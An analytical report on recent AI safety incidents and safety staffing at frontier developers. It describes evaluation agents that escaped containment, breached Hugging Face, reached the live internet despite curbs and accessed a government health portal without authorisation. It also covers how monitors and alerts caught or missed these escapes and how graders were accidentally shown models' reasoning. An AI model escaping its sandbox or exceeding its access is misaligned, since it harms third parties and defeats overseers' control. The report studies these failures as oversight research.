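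OpenAI was also not monitoring these evaluations, although it already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Business Today reported that when the company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI's researchers had used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert also helps only if the person who receives it makes a better decision than the on-call staff did in June.

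OpenAI's response addressed staffing and responsibilities more directly than its response after GPT-4o. The company wrote clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It extended monitoring to all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, but its public summary did not give their number or previous jobs.

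A real incident soon tested the new rules. On September 20, 2026, the model mentioned earlier reached the live internet. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer was looking at it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether they should stop it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

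OpenAI had introduced its 30-minute limit for unresolved alerts in August (Fortune, 2026). If the limit applied, the run should have ended about 45 minutes after the model got out, instead of nearly three hours. It may not have applied, because OpenAI intended it for the most severe alerts, and the monitoring system had rated some similar cases as less serious than it should have, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

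OpenAI also found that some alerts had been misinterpreted. When an agent failed to get the information it requested, this was sometimes taken as a sign that it had not reached the outside world, even though its requests had gone out. It is unclear whether people or software drew this conclusion. A network engineer would be unlikely to make this mistake, because a request can leave a network even if no useful answer comes back.

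Detection time had fallen from weeks in July to minutes, and most of the remaining delay was in deciding what to do. The automatic stop may have made that decision harder, because a tired reviewer could easily assume that a run it hadn't halted was safe. Regular drills with the automatic stop switched off would prepare staff for this, but neither news report mentions whether OpenAI had held any.

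OpenAI abandoned the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It restarted training on October 1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It also revised the procedures for responders. OpenAI showed it can act on a warning by halting its most valuable work for more than a week, so the confusion on September 20 seems to have been about who should act and on what evidence.

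### Faults that nobody saw

Anthropic's customers noticed a set of faults in 2025 well before the company understood them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The first, introduced on August 5, sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spreads requests among servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes excluded the most likely next word from a model's choices.

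Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual feedback. It began investigating in late August and fixed the first bug on September 4, 30 days after introducing it. The fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the problem, recorded on September 12 that engineers had identified all the root causes.

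The company's tests did not catch when a change to the servers made the model worse, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still reaches a good answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so people with the skill to diagnose the bugs couldn't see the examples they needed. Relaxing those rules would give customers less protection.

Engineers exposed the third bug in August 2025 when they rewrote the code and removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a related fault. They believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the compiler bug, so the workaround's author could not have warned anyone about it in a handover. The compiler's own engineers were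 best placed to understand it, and Anthropic sent them an example of the failure.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, continuous checks on its live systems, and better debugging tools. It announced no change in staffing or training. The bugs made answers worse but not dangerous. The incident is relevant to safety because the automated filters on a released model also depend on software that engineers keep changing. A filter that failed on 0.8% of requests would probably attract fewer complaints than Thai characters in an English sentence, since the people who benefited from the failure would have no reason to report it.

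In the second case, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it had accidentally shown graders the step-by-step reasoning of several recent models during training. Developers want to keep this reasoning from graders. OpenAI found the error after building a program to detect such mistakes and running it on past training runs.

Anthropic had made the same mistake. A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, much smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes these cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning).

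Redwood's researchers offered what they said was a guess about the cause: many groups at Anthropic probably build training tasks in parallel, any of them can make this mistake, and perhaps nobody had the job of checking them all. They thought that reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would likely have exposed the 8% error. Indeed, if 8% of examples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. At OpenAI, one affected model had the faulty grader in 1.5% of its training attempts, and 100 random examples would miss that about one time in five.

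Manual checks are much less useful for rarer errors. The smaller fault in Opus 4.6 affected under 0.01% of examples, so a reviewer would have to read at least 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Redwood suggested an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the score changes. Even a skilled reviewer who reads the examples by hand has to know that the company considers visible reasoning a fault. With an earlier model, Opus 4, Anthropic's staff were apparently unsure whether they were trying to avoid it.

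Redwood estimates that one person could have noticed the 8% error in a few hours and set up a fairly reliable process for catching such errors in a couple of weeks. A simple shortage of staff is therefore an unlikely explanation, since companies of this size can spare an engineer for two weeks if someone is responsible for asking.

The consequences were probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that its error did little damage. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the models, but he thought it could not rule out a subtle effect, such as a model learning to leave out rare mentions of bad goals. Still, both companies' errors undermined a safety check and lasted through the training of more than one model, which is a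 long time for such a fault.

### A change that skipped review

Before dawn on May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about other subjects. Someone had changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with each user's message. xAI said the change broke its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the normal review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

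Catching this change required no rare expertise. Almost any reviewer who read the new instruction would have questioned it, so the failure was in the software, which let someone skip review. Training can help an employee who doesn't know that prompts need review, but stopping one who knows and can ignore the rule takes a technical barrier. xAI did not make clear which case this was. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company also did not say what happened to the staff involved.

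xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could inspect them. According to the statement that VentureBeat reprinted, it also planned a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. Of the responses to the six incidents, this was the only one that included a new team of people.

### Sorting the causes

An incident may happen because the people involved lacked knowledge, there were too few of them, one group failed to pass on what it knew, their tools were weak, or the experts lacked the authority to act. It helps to separate these explanations because each calls for a different remedy.

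| Incident | Missing knowledge | Too few people | Poor handover | Weak tools | Expertise without authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Perhaps | No information | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Grok's prompt | No information | Perhaps | No information | Yes | Perhaps |
| Claude server bugs | Yes | No information | Perhaps | Yes | No information |
| Graded reasoning | Perhaps | Unlikely | Perhaps | Yes | No information |
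| Hugging Face breach | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No information |
| September 2026 alert | Perhaps | No information | No information | Yes | Perhaps |

Weak tools contributed to every incident, but this is partly a matter of definition, because most of the missing tools were missing as a result of someone's earlier decision. OpenAI had people studying emotional reliance but did not turn their work into a release test, and it had monitors for reasoning but did not run them on its hacking evaluations. Engineers also tend to look for causes that they can fix with software, and it is more comfortable to publish that a test wasn't sensitive enough than that the person on call didn't understand the alert.

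Anthropic's compiler bug is the only incident for which missing knowledge is the clearest explanation. In the other incidents, somebody at the company usually knew the relevant fact or rule, but the person making the decision did not know it or did not act on it. No company's account attributes its incident to a lack of formal qualifications. Hiring more people with doctorates would have done little to help the GPT-4o designers, who were already experienced, or the July responders, who needed a message from the team that had seen the agents in May.

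The Hugging Face breach is the strongest case of poor handover. Teams that were all still at the company failed to pass information to each other, so the problem was not an employee leaving without briefing a replacement. No account blames an incident on someone's departure. That is weak evidence that departures are harmless, since a company may not know what a former employee would have noticed, and has little reason to disclose it if it does.

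The GPT-4o release is a good example of expertise without authority, although the experts' warning was vague. The problem at OpenAI in June 2026 was closer to the reverse, because the on-call staff had the authority to decide whether the evaluation continued but did so without recognising the danger. In September, responders hesitated even though the August rules gave them grounds to stop a run. Giving experts a veto would not have solved either problem. Responders with the power to stop a run also need to know what other teams have seen and what the company expects them to do when the evidence is unclear.

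The accounts give the least detail about staffing levels, omitting how many responders were on duty, how many alerts each had to handle, and how long they had been working. xAI's plan for a round-the-clock team and OpenAI's transfer of staff suggest that both companies wanted more people on this work, but a company may add staff after an incident just to show that it is responding. Without workload figures, outsiders can't tell whether responders reviewed the June alert carefully or in a hurry.

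David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, puts more weight on time pressure than the companies do. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped write its Preparedness Framework. In an Atlantic article summarised in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he argued that the company rushes from one launch to the next without enough care. He wants developers to plan as nuclear plants and airports do, with enough layers of protection that an ordinary human mistake doesn't lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it did both that September. Robinson's view alone can't establish how often haste causes errors, but haste could have caused several of the lapses above, and the companies' accounts give too little detail to rule this out.

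### Why the sample is biased

Outsiders had noticed four of the six problems before the companies explained them. Users saw ChatGPT's flattery, Grok's political replies and Claude's errors, and Hugging Face found intruders on its servers. OpenAI itself found and reported the other two, its graded reasoning and the September alert. The sample therefore contains too many faults that users can see and too few that only staff would recognise.

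Companies also decide what outside investigators examine. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face incident, and they received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity and spoke to staff. But OpenAI limited their analysis to July 7 to 13, Forlini reported. The sighting in May, the alert in June, the repair that began on July 5 and the final alert on July 19 all fall outside those dates. The organisations' 91-page report therefore mainly covers what the agents did, and OpenAI remains the main source on what its staff noticed and decided.

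Forlini also found that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions researchers had given the agents. US congressman Greg Casar asked the company for logs of its security incidents but did not get them, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), which called OpenAI's answers insufficient. The company had legal reasons for caution. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the breach and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company in that position is unlikely to volunteer that the engineer on duty was new or that a team was understaffed.

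The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how hard it looks for them. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new internal process for staff to report problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It had also begun a review of past agent activity that it expected to last months. In one case, an agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on June 18. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, and told the Australian government on September 10. A developer that never searched its old logs would not have published such a case, and would have looked safer as a result.

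Even well-informed outsiders can read too much into a clean record. In its article on Anthropic's exposed reasoning, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same error, and said it had heard that people there were working hard to prevent it. OpenAI later reported that it had made the error too. Redwood's praise was cautious, but it couldn't have known about an error that OpenAI hadn't yet found or disclosed.

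Near misses are published even less often. If a reviewer spots a bad prompt, or a virologist corrects a score before the release meeting, the company has no incident to explain. These cases would be the best evidence of what skilled staff contribute, because they involve people catching errors that tools had missed. Without them, and without a count of the reviews and alerts that staff handled correctly, the six incidents can't be used to calculate an error rate or to determine whether OpenAI, which had most of the incidents, is less careful than its competitors or more willing to publish.

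None of the six incidents involved evaluators wrongly concluding that a model lacked a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Evaluators may be good at detecting such abilities, or they may have missed some without anyone finding out.

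## How many people do safety work, and what are their backgrounds?

AI developers say little about their staffing, whether or not there has been an incident. When the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked four of them about their safety staff, they declined to give figures. Outsiders have had to count people from LinkedIn profiles and company websites. Their totals for the same company can differ by a factor of three, partly because they define safety work differently.

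### Counts by developer

Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate, and published the result on March 18 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The column doesn't give a percentage, but others, including Mentat in the unsigned commentary *Safety's rounding error*, have divided 373 by 11,000 to get 3.4%. The share is slightly lower than that, because the workforce was larger than 11,000.

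Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety staff that included people who protect users' mental health as well as people who align or secure models. It also counted research fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Many bounty participants presumably work for someone else, so they fit poorly in a count of full-time staff. Glass.ai tried to catch safety staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", but it could find only people who leave a public trace, and security engineers have good reason not to publicise what they protect. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but none of them gave a number of its own.

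A September 2025 tally of the whole AI safety field defined the work more narrowly. It listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated from their websites how many full-time equivalent (FTE) staff each employed. It counted about 620 FTEs in technical research and 490 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from about 400 in total in 2022. By this count, the large developers employ only about one in seven technical safety researchers, and many of the others work at non-profits, universities and government institutes. The tally probably misses many people, because it leaves out researchers whose employers don't describe their work as AI safety.

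| Developer | Technical safety research, September 2025 (FTEs) | Governance, September 2025 (FTEs) | All safety-related work, March 2026 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | No figure | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | No separate figure |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | No separate figure |
| xAI | No figure | No figure | No separate figure |
| Meta | 5 | No figure | Outside the count |
| Chinese developers | No figure | No figure | Outside the count |
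| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI together | – | – | 373 |
| Source | Field tally | Field tally | Glass.ai, in Mint |

Anthropic is the only company with a figure from both counts. The figures, 40 and 119, differ partly because the counts used different definitions and partly because the company grew quickly in the six months between them.

Subtracting Anthropic's 119 from the total leaves 254 people at the other three companies. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, without naming a source. If those figures used Glass.ai's definition, Google DeepMind would have only about 50 safety staff in a workforce that Olson puts at about 4,000. That is possible, but the figures more likely reflect different ways of counting.

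The evidence for xAI is mostly testimony. Its former safety team had left by early 2026, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026). *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* (The Decoder) quotes a former employee as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Unhappy former employees are not neutral witnesses, and neither report mentions the round-the-clock monitoring team that xAI promised after its chatbot's "white genocide" answers in 2025. Still, xAI has published nothing that contradicts these reports, and it didn't respond to Olson's request for comment.

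Meta's figure of five covers only the alignment and safety group in its superintelligence effort, so it is a poor guide to safety staffing across the company. There appears to be no public count for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The 2025 tally includes a research group at Peking University and several Chinese non-profits, but no Chinese company. Even with good data, a comparison would be difficult because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, which leaves less for safeguards staff to do after release and makes pre-release testers more important.

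### How the definition changes the share

The share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety depends heavily on which roles are counted. The company had roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026, according to another Olson column quoted in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (englundmacro, 2026). The 40 technical researchers in the earlier tally would be 2% of that total. Glass.ai's broader group of 119, which includes safeguards, security and other safety-related roles, would be 6%.

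Neither figure accounts for people who do safety work part of the time, and no developer has published data on them. If a quarter of Anthropic's other 1,881 employees spent a tenth of their time on safety, that would add 470 people but only 47 FTEs, raising the share to about 8%. If the company counted each of those people as a full member of safety staff, the share would be 29%. The company could therefore truthfully report any figure from 2% to 29% for the same work, depending on how it counted.

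The narrow count of alignment researchers also leaves out other people whose work matters to safety. It would not include David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Even the broad count probably omits most of the infrastructure engineers and release managers who can accidentally disable a safeguard.

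The share also depends on the size of the whole company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If it still had the 119 safety staff counted in March, their share would have fallen to 2.2%. It would have needed about 315 to stay at 6%. Anthropic hasn't said which number is closer to its actual safety staff in September, so the March count can't be used to calculate the September share.

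A safety team can grow even as its share of a company's staff falls. If a company of 2,000 with 119 safety staff hires 30 more and 970 people for other work, its safety team grows by a quarter while its share drops from 6% to 5%. Something like this may well be happening, because developers have been recruiting heavily in sales.

### What job postings reveal

The best public evidence on recruitment is *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. It covers roles open at leading developers in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related roles, including engineers who help customers adopt the products, rose from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic over the previous year, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

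Denain and Hutcheson did not give a separate share for safety roles. They reported that OpenAI had 21 openings for its chip-design effort, about 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings altogether and about 50 in research. Safety research would be some part of those 50, while safeguards and security engineers would probably fall into other categories. These percentages don't show how many safety staff OpenAI wanted to hire or how many it already had.

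Postings also show who a company is trying to hire, which may be very different from who already works there. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, 20 openings on one team could mean that the team is large and growing or that it doesn't exist yet. One listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. A company whose safety team is full would have no safety openings, so judging it by its careers page would make it look negligent.

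The postings are more useful for finding safety-critical work that isn't labelled as safety. Anthropic was recruiting for a team that manages relationships with outside vendors and builds reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. OpenAI was hiring researchers to develop training methods that use simulators and synthetic feedback. The companies describe these roles as work on new capabilities, so a search for safety staff could easily miss them, even though the people in them influence whether a model learns to cheat.

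Outside contractors do some of this work. xAI had 27 openings for in-house "human data" staff, who label examples for training, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings for them. Denain and Hutcheson note that other developers tend to outsource the labelling or recruit for it less visibly. A contractor who misjudges which of two answers is safer can pass that error on to the model. Outsiders know even less about contractors' training than about employees'.

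### Degrees, experience and specialisms

Developers do not appear to publish how many of their safety staff have doctorates or how long those staff have worked in the field. Job titles are little help, since a "member of technical staff" at these companies could be a recent graduate or a former professor. Job listings are also unreliable evidence, because a company may ask for a particular degree and hire someone without it.

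The evidence is better on how long Anthropic's employees have worked there. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At least four in five employees must have joined in those 21 months. If the February figure of 2,000 is right, more than 60% had been there for less than eight months. The safety teams may have grown more slowly than the rest of the company, and new recruits may bring long experience from elsewhere. But the Indian software study found that teams did better when their members had worked together before, and few people in a company growing this fast can have worked together for long.

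After reports in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI organises its safety work by type of hazard, with someone senior in charge of each. The statement doesn't show whether the leader for biology and chemistry is a virologist, or how many people on their team could mark a virology test.

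### Training in safety engineering

Airlines and nuclear operators rely on safety engineers, who are trained to find how a system could cause harm before it does. It is not known how many people at AI developers have this training. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Mylius's STPA paper, which examined how developers' safety frameworks describe the search for hazards. The frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method. A company with many trained safety engineers would probably use such a method and might be expected to mention it, although the frameworks also omit most other facts about staff.

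Mylius expected some companies to object that they had nobody suitable to do STPA and could not recruit anyone. This was a prediction, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. He answered that people can learn the method through courses and that outside experts are available. He proposed a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat with help from colleagues who know the system in detail. Someone who already works in system safety would need a few weeks to learn STPA. A machine-learning engineer would presumably need longer, because they would also have to learn the way of thinking behind it.

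Skill in searching for hazards systematically matters more now than when Mylius published the paper in 2025, because OpenAI has since adopted safety cases for frontier training. Safety cases are structured arguments about risk, a tool from safety engineering. Mylius argues that they can't provide a high level of assurance without a systematic search for hazards, because otherwise nobody knows what they leave out. An excellent alignment researcher could write a convincing case about every hazard she has thought of and still miss an interaction between two teams that causes an accident. A colleague with the same background, asked to write the dissent, may well miss it too.

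Formal training does not guarantee good work. Mylius draws on the 2009 Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan, which advised that safety analysis should lead to action. The inquiry found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had treated it largely as paperwork. One or two safety engineers with access to the right colleagues might do more for an AI developer than a large department that mainly produces documents.

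### Dedicated or embedded staff

Olson interprets the small numbers as neglect. In her view, companies' spending shows their priorities, and spending on safety roles looks negligible next to spending on more powerful systems. Her comparison is indirect, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and others who don't make models more powerful. If a third of the employees did that work, there would be about one safety worker for every ten of them.

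Her argument about money is stronger. Anthropic spent about $322,000 per employee in one quarter of 2026, most of it in shares, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). At that rate, 100 more safety staff would cost about $130 million a year, which is less than half a percent of the company's revenue over the previous 12 months. Anthropic could afford them but may not be able to find them, since few people know both machine learning and virology. That excuse doesn't apply to work that a good software engineer could do, such as the check on training data that Redwood Research thought would take one person a couple of weeks.

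Anthropic made two distinct replies to Olson. It said that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", and that Glass.ai had greatly underestimated the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. A company can count the people with that day job even if they are spread across teams, so Anthropic could have answered Glass.ai's estimate with a number of its own.

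The claim about embedding is harder to check, and companies with very different records make it. After the departures from xAI, Elon Musk said that "everyone's job is safety" there and dismissed separate safety teams as powerless groups meant to reassure outsiders. Thezvi, who reported the remarks, took them as a bad sign. Anthropic and xAI may differ enormously in how much safety work their engineers do, but the two statements don't show this.

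AI developers have good reasons to put safety specialists in ordinary engineering teams. The Microsoft study of Windows linked failures to people who changed code they rarely worked on, and a safety engineer visiting from another department is in that position. If one of OpenAI's researchers on emotional reliance had worked on the release team, she might have noticed that the GPT-4o update wasn't being tested for flattery.

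But when everyone shares a task, it can end up that no one takes responsibility for it. Redwood Research suspected this had happened when Anthropic repeatedly exposed its models' reasoning to graders. Embedding specialists in other teams also exposes them to those teams' deadlines. In one of Mylius's imagined failures, staff detect an agent trying to steal code but delay shutting it down because important research is unfinished. They tell themselves that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. An embedded specialist whose manager needed the research finished would find it even harder to object.

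A developer can combine the two arrangements by placing specialists in engineering teams while a separate head of safety sets their priorities and judges their work. OpenAI's description of its staff seems close to this. The Financial Times reported that senior preparedness staff moved to other teams to handle risks such as cyber and biological threats, while OpenAI said that its leaders in these areas all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. These accounts could both be true. It is unclear, however, how independent the head of safety is. In July 2026 OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president role, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). If one executive is responsible for both, a specialist may have to raise an objection with the person whose project it would delay.

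### What data would decide it

A single FTE figure would not resolve this dispute, because a developer could reach a high total by counting a tenth of everyone's week. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, requests a figure of this kind in its survey. A more informative report would list each safety-critical task, how many people do it, how much of their time it takes, and how many models or alerts they handle. Six people who evaluate two models a year have a different job from six who evaluate twenty, even if both teams make up 3% of the workforce. Headcounts also leave out work done by AI tools, such as Claude, which Anthropic already uses to automate some evaluations and safety audits.

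A developer could use time records to test the claim about embedding. If engineers spend a tenth of their time on safety in a quiet month but almost none in the fortnight before a launch, the records would support the critics, however many people the company includes in its total. The developer could also plant the same faults in work that dedicated reviewers and embedded engineers check, once in a quiet month and once just before a release. If the embedded engineers found as many faults as the dedicated reviewers both times, Anthropic would have a good answer to Olson. If they missed far more just before the release, adding their hours to the safety total would make the company look better prepared than it is.

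## How concentrated is the expertise, and what is lost when people leave?

Even an accurate headcount would not show how many people can do each task. A safety team of 50 still has a key-person dependency if only one member can judge the answers to a virology test. Software engineers measure this kind of weakness with the truck factor, the number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck before a project was in serious trouble. The measure also applies to resignations, which do the same damage and are much more common.

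### Measuring concentration

The truck factor is the smallest number of departures that leaves more than half of a system without anyone who knows it. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, worked out a way to estimate it from a software project's record of changes. They give each developer a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

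FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if she didn't. DL is the number of changes she has made to it, and AC is the number other people have made. If she creates a file and changes it five times, and her colleagues change it 20 times, her score is about 4.2. A colleague who made one of those 20 changes scores about 2.4. A developer counts as knowing the file if her score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score for that file, so the creator counts and the colleague doesn't. A program then removes the developer who knows the most files, checks how many files still have somebody who knows them, and repeats this until fewer than half do.

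Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The truck factor was one in 45 of them (34%) and two in another 42. The core of the Linux operating system had the highest, at 57. The result depends heavily on what counts as part of the system. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included thousands of short installation recipes from volunteers, and 2 without them. An AI developer could likewise make its safety work look more robust than it is by including routine tasks that almost anyone can do.

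The researchers also asked the projects' developers whether losing these people would cause trouble. Developers at 30 of the 57 projects with a clear answer agreed at least partly. Most of those who disagreed said somebody else could take over. That is a reasonable hope for an open-source project, which any volunteer can join, but an AI developer can't invite volunteers to take over its confidential tests for weapons knowledge. The method also depends on people understanding the code they submit, which is doubtful when an AI tool wrote it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines this problem.

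The same idea works for tasks as well as files. Imagine a safety team of six people, A to F, with five tasks:

| Task | People who can do it |
|---|---|
| Biology tests | A |
| Cyber tests | B, C |
| Monitoring | C, D, E |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | E, F |
| Incident command | A, D |

Losing more than half of the tasks means losing three. If A and D leave, the biology tests and incident command both end, but each remaining task still has two people. Ending a third task takes two more departures, such as B and C. No combination of fewer than four departures ends three tasks, so the truck factor is four. If A alone resigns, nobody can run the biology tests and D becomes the only person able to command the response to an incident, even though a truck factor of four looks very safe for a team of six.

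Real retention rates suggest how likely each event is. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If each of the six people independently has a 20% chance of leaving within two years, and nobody replaces them, the team has a one in five chance of losing its biology tests and about a one in 200 chance of losing three or more tasks. A manager who relied on the truck factor would prepare for the second event, which is much less likely.

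Avelino and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all files as equally important, although a software project can survive without some files but not others. For a safety team, a more useful measure is the number of people who have shown they can do each task, starting with the task that has the fewest. A developer could count these people in a few days. Outsiders lack the information to do so and have to rely on news of who has left.

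### Who left, and where they went

Resignations and transfers have different effects, though news reports often list them together as losses. An employee who changes teams can still answer former teammates' questions. One who joins a competitor takes her skills out of the company but not out of the industry, and one who leaves AI work takes them out of both.

OpenAI has broken up several safety teams and moved their members elsewhere. Its Superalignment team, which studied how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, lost both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and distributed its work (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*). Later that year, the company absorbed its AGI Readiness team into other teams when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned to work on AI policy.

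In February 2026 OpenAI transferred the seven members of its Mission Alignment team to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. This probably had little effect on the company's ability to detect hazards, because the team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company that summer.

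The disputed reorganisation of the preparedness team matters more, because that team assessed catastrophic risks. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead it. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, reports that he stayed at OpenAI after the changes in July but moved to work on AI that can improve itself. He had led the team for about six months at most. Constantin noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but argued that no single team now had the whole picture. Some of the work continued, since OpenAI announced on August 18 that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. That is reassuring about the cyber tests, but outsiders can't tell from it who was running the biology tests.

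Several people have moved between developers. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Lilian Weng, who headed OpenAI's safety systems, left in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. Kyle Kosic, who led engineering infrastructure at xAI, returned to OpenAI the same year.

xAI has lost the most senior people. All 11 of the co-founders Elon Musk recruited had reportedly gone by the end of March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). One of them, Jimmy Ba, a University of Toronto professor, had led the company's safety work, and he announced no new job when he left in February. An outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, stayed on. Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026), which traced where the founders went, found it unclear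 who now led engineering infrastructure. That gap could be as serious as Ba's departure, because infrastructure engineers can weaken a safeguard without realising it.

Another xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He now runs an AI safety think tank, so he is still in the field, but he can no longer correct faults inside xAI.

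Mrinank Sharma is the clearest case of someone leaving the field. He had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since it began in early 2025. His work there included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first AI safety cases, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reported that he resigned in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. Few people have experience of both biological safeguards and safety cases, and no other developer gained his expertise.

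It is not known where many of the people who left later went. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Achiam; and Chloé Bakalar, who was reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, which would give that job a truck factor of one. Commercial leaders left around the same time. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who described the executive departures as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. If that applied to the safety leaders, OpenAI may have lost less than the list suggests, but the source was anonymous and may have meant the sales side. ETV Bharat reported that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

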